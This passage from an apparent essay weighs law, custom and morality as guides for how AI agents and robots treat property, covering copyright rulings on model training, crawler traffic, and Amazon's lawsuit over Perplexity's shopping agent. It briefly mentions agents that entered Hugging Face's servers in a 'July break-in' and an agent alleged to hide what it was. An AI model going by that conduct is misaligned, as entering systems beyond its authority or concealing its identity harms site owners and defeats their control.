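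Custom works best for a shared field that villagers have grazed for centuries without any document. The law may list the field as the state's or as nobody's, although some legal systems turn long use into a right. Locke's theory is even worse, because colonists used it to argue that unploughed land was going to waste. By that reasoning, Ana's robot could plough the field at night and make it hers. A robot that follows the custom puts out four sheep, but it still needs a way to notice if the custom has always shut out a few poor families.

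"Follow the law" is an ambiguous instruction when property crosses a border. Thieves stole some Japanese carvings from an English collector named Winkworth and took them to Italy, where a buyer bought them in good faith and later sent them to London for auction. English law would normally have left the title with Winkworth, but Italian law could give it to an honest buyer. An English court held in 1980 that Italian law applied, because the carvings were in Italy when the buyer bought them. So lawyers have rules for choosing between legal systems, and a machine could apply this one to a physical object such as a ladder. The rule doesn't work for things without a clear location, such as data.

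These cases support using the law as the default, because its sources are public and there is someone to settle disputes. Custom can fill the gaps, and a short list of moral prohibitions has to override both. People will disagree about that list too, though less about its first entry than about most property questions.

### Copying books and web pages

Copying a book differs from taking a ladder because the author still has the original. Locke's theory supports authors because they did the work, but copying also seems to leave "enough and as good" for everyone else.

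Courts have looked at how developers got the copies and at what they did with them. In June 2025, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not that it could build a permanent library from pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A bought copy and a pirated copy could contain identical text, so a machine would again need a record of how each was obtained.

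Countries also disagree. In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. The models and the statutes were different, but a developer who offers one model in both countries can't assign it a single location and apply only that country's law.

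Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Search engines mostly complied, and by custom they sent readers to the sites they copied. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, showing that by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every reader it sent back. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this figure, because that July it began to block AI crawlers by default and to offer site owners a way to charge them. But even a much lower ratio would mean that site owners no longer get enough readers in return to make the custom worth keeping, so it no longer justifies the copying.

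### The shop that refuses to serve your agent

Suppose Ben lets Ana fetch tools from his shed whenever she likes, and one day she sends her robot instead. Ben objects that it might knock over his shelves. He also sells honey at the shed door, and may lose sales if Ana doesn't come herself.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is similar. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon using a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025, complaining of security risks and of an agent that hid what it was. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

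A judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a temporary ban, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received directions from them, but only the customer's browser connected to Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer had probably accessed Amazon's computers. A court might well rule differently on an agent that logged in from its maker's servers.

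Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person", which is nearly the opposite of the legal position O'Keefe and his co-authors want. The court left Amazon free to sue over its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling survived a further challenge in September.

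Zhang and Xu ask who *should* decide. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have a machine do what she may already do by hand. She remains the account holder and can withdraw that authority at any time. The right doesn't let the machine scrape the site or bypass its security.

In their model, the user sets up routines, the agent's maker adapts the agent to the site, and the platform secures its systems. All three make these investments before they bargain. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform may refuse any agent, the user and the maker can earn nothing without it. If a delegation right let them earn 12 units on their own, each would receive 2 more units and the platform 4 fewer. The amount they could earn on their own grows with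 their investment, so the right also gives them a reason to invest more.

The drawback is that the maker spends too little on safety, because leaked data, fraud and overloaded servers partly harm other people and the maker gains only part of the benefit of preventing them. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform must admit any agent that meets a published standard and may turn away one that doesn't. In their simulation, platform control falls 19.5 per cent short of the best possible result, user control 17.5 per cent and certified delegation 9.5 per cent.

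Zhang and Xu say they chose the settings to illustrate the argument, but those settings make safety almost irrelevant. The harm can never exceed 0.15 units, while the total value is about 9. In their shopping example, $3.73 billion of the gain comes from extra investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. When they raised the risk and assumed that makers put just 15 per cent of their effort into security, platform control beat user control in 46 per cent of the cases they compared. The listed settings also leave out the cost of running the certification scheme, which would lose its advantage over user control if that cost exceeded 8 per cent of the best possible total. The best standard is stricter than makers would meet voluntarily, so someone would have to subsidise or compel them.

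Supporters of open access focus first on the user. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should inherit the access of the person it works for, and that sites should slow heavy traffic instead of blocking it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

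The case for platform control is stronger where an account holds other people's information. If Ana's agent reads her messages, it also reads what her friends wrote. They never agreed to that, and her right to delegate doesn't allow her to consent on their behalf.

Bandara and colleagues would also have agents identify themselves in each request. That seems right, since a robot shouldn't enter Ben's shed by posing as Ana. But identification makes agents easy to block, and Perplexity had declined to send the signal that would have let Amazon block its agent. Requiring agents to identify themselves is therefore fair to users only if the platform also needs a reason to refuse them. Certification supplies such a reason, provided the platform doesn't run it alone. Zhang and Xu warn that a platform could use safety rules to keep out rivals, and they see a stronger case for independent auditors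 where the platform competes with the agents' makers.

### What developers have written down

Developers publish their own rules too. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has included rules to comply with applicable laws and respect creators and their rights since its first version in 2024. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 leaves more to judgement. Under it, Claude should act like a conscientious professional, who stays within what the client has authorised, takes care with any access the client has given and doesn't harm outsiders on the client's behalf. Claude should also respect creators' rights without treating every use of an existing work as an infringement.

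These rules are clear enough about shoplifting and piracy. The agents would also have stayed out of Hugging Face's servers if they had followed the rule to stay within their authority. But neither document defines ownership or ranks law, morality and custom when they conflict over who owns something. In the hammer example, "comply with applicable laws" permits the sale, but "don't harm outsiders" may forbid it, depending on whether Ben has lost something that was his.

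### When the title is in doubt

A machine doesn't always have to settle who owns a thing before it acts. If Ana and Ben agree that the robot may use the hammer, it doesn't matter which of them owns it. When ownership is in doubt, the robot could therefore leave the thing where it is and ask everyone with a serious claim. If they can't be reached or don't agree, it would take only actions that it can undo and that no claimant has refused, and keep a record that all of them can see. Some of the agents in the July break-in did much of this among themselves when a shared file went missing.

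The fallback is slow because each job must pass all three sets of rules. If the law, moral rights and custom each allowed nine out of ten of the robot's jobs, and their refusals were independent, only 73 per cent of the jobs would pass. The fallback also gives power to anyone willing to object, much as an absolute right against stray light would let one neighbour keep Ana's lamp off. The robot could ask objectors what their claim rests on, and let an objection lapse unless they take it to someone who can decide, but both measures favour people who have time and know the rules.

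Leaving things as they are favours whoever has the thing now, even a thief's grandchildren, and the longer everyone waits, the more the law and the neighbours come to regard the present holder as the owner. The record can reduce this unfairness if it shows when a claim was made and the people who eventually decide agree not to count the delay against the claimant. The fallback must never apply to people, because a machine that left an escaped slave "where he was" until the parties agreed would be helping his master.

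Acting reversibly is easy with a hammer, which the robot can put back, but it may be impossible with data. Once an agent has sent Ben's messages to another company's server, deleting its own copy doesn't undo the disclosure, and removing a single book from a trained model is difficult and hard to verify. In those cases, the fallback of acting reversibly means not copying until the claimants agree, which puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals copy anyway.
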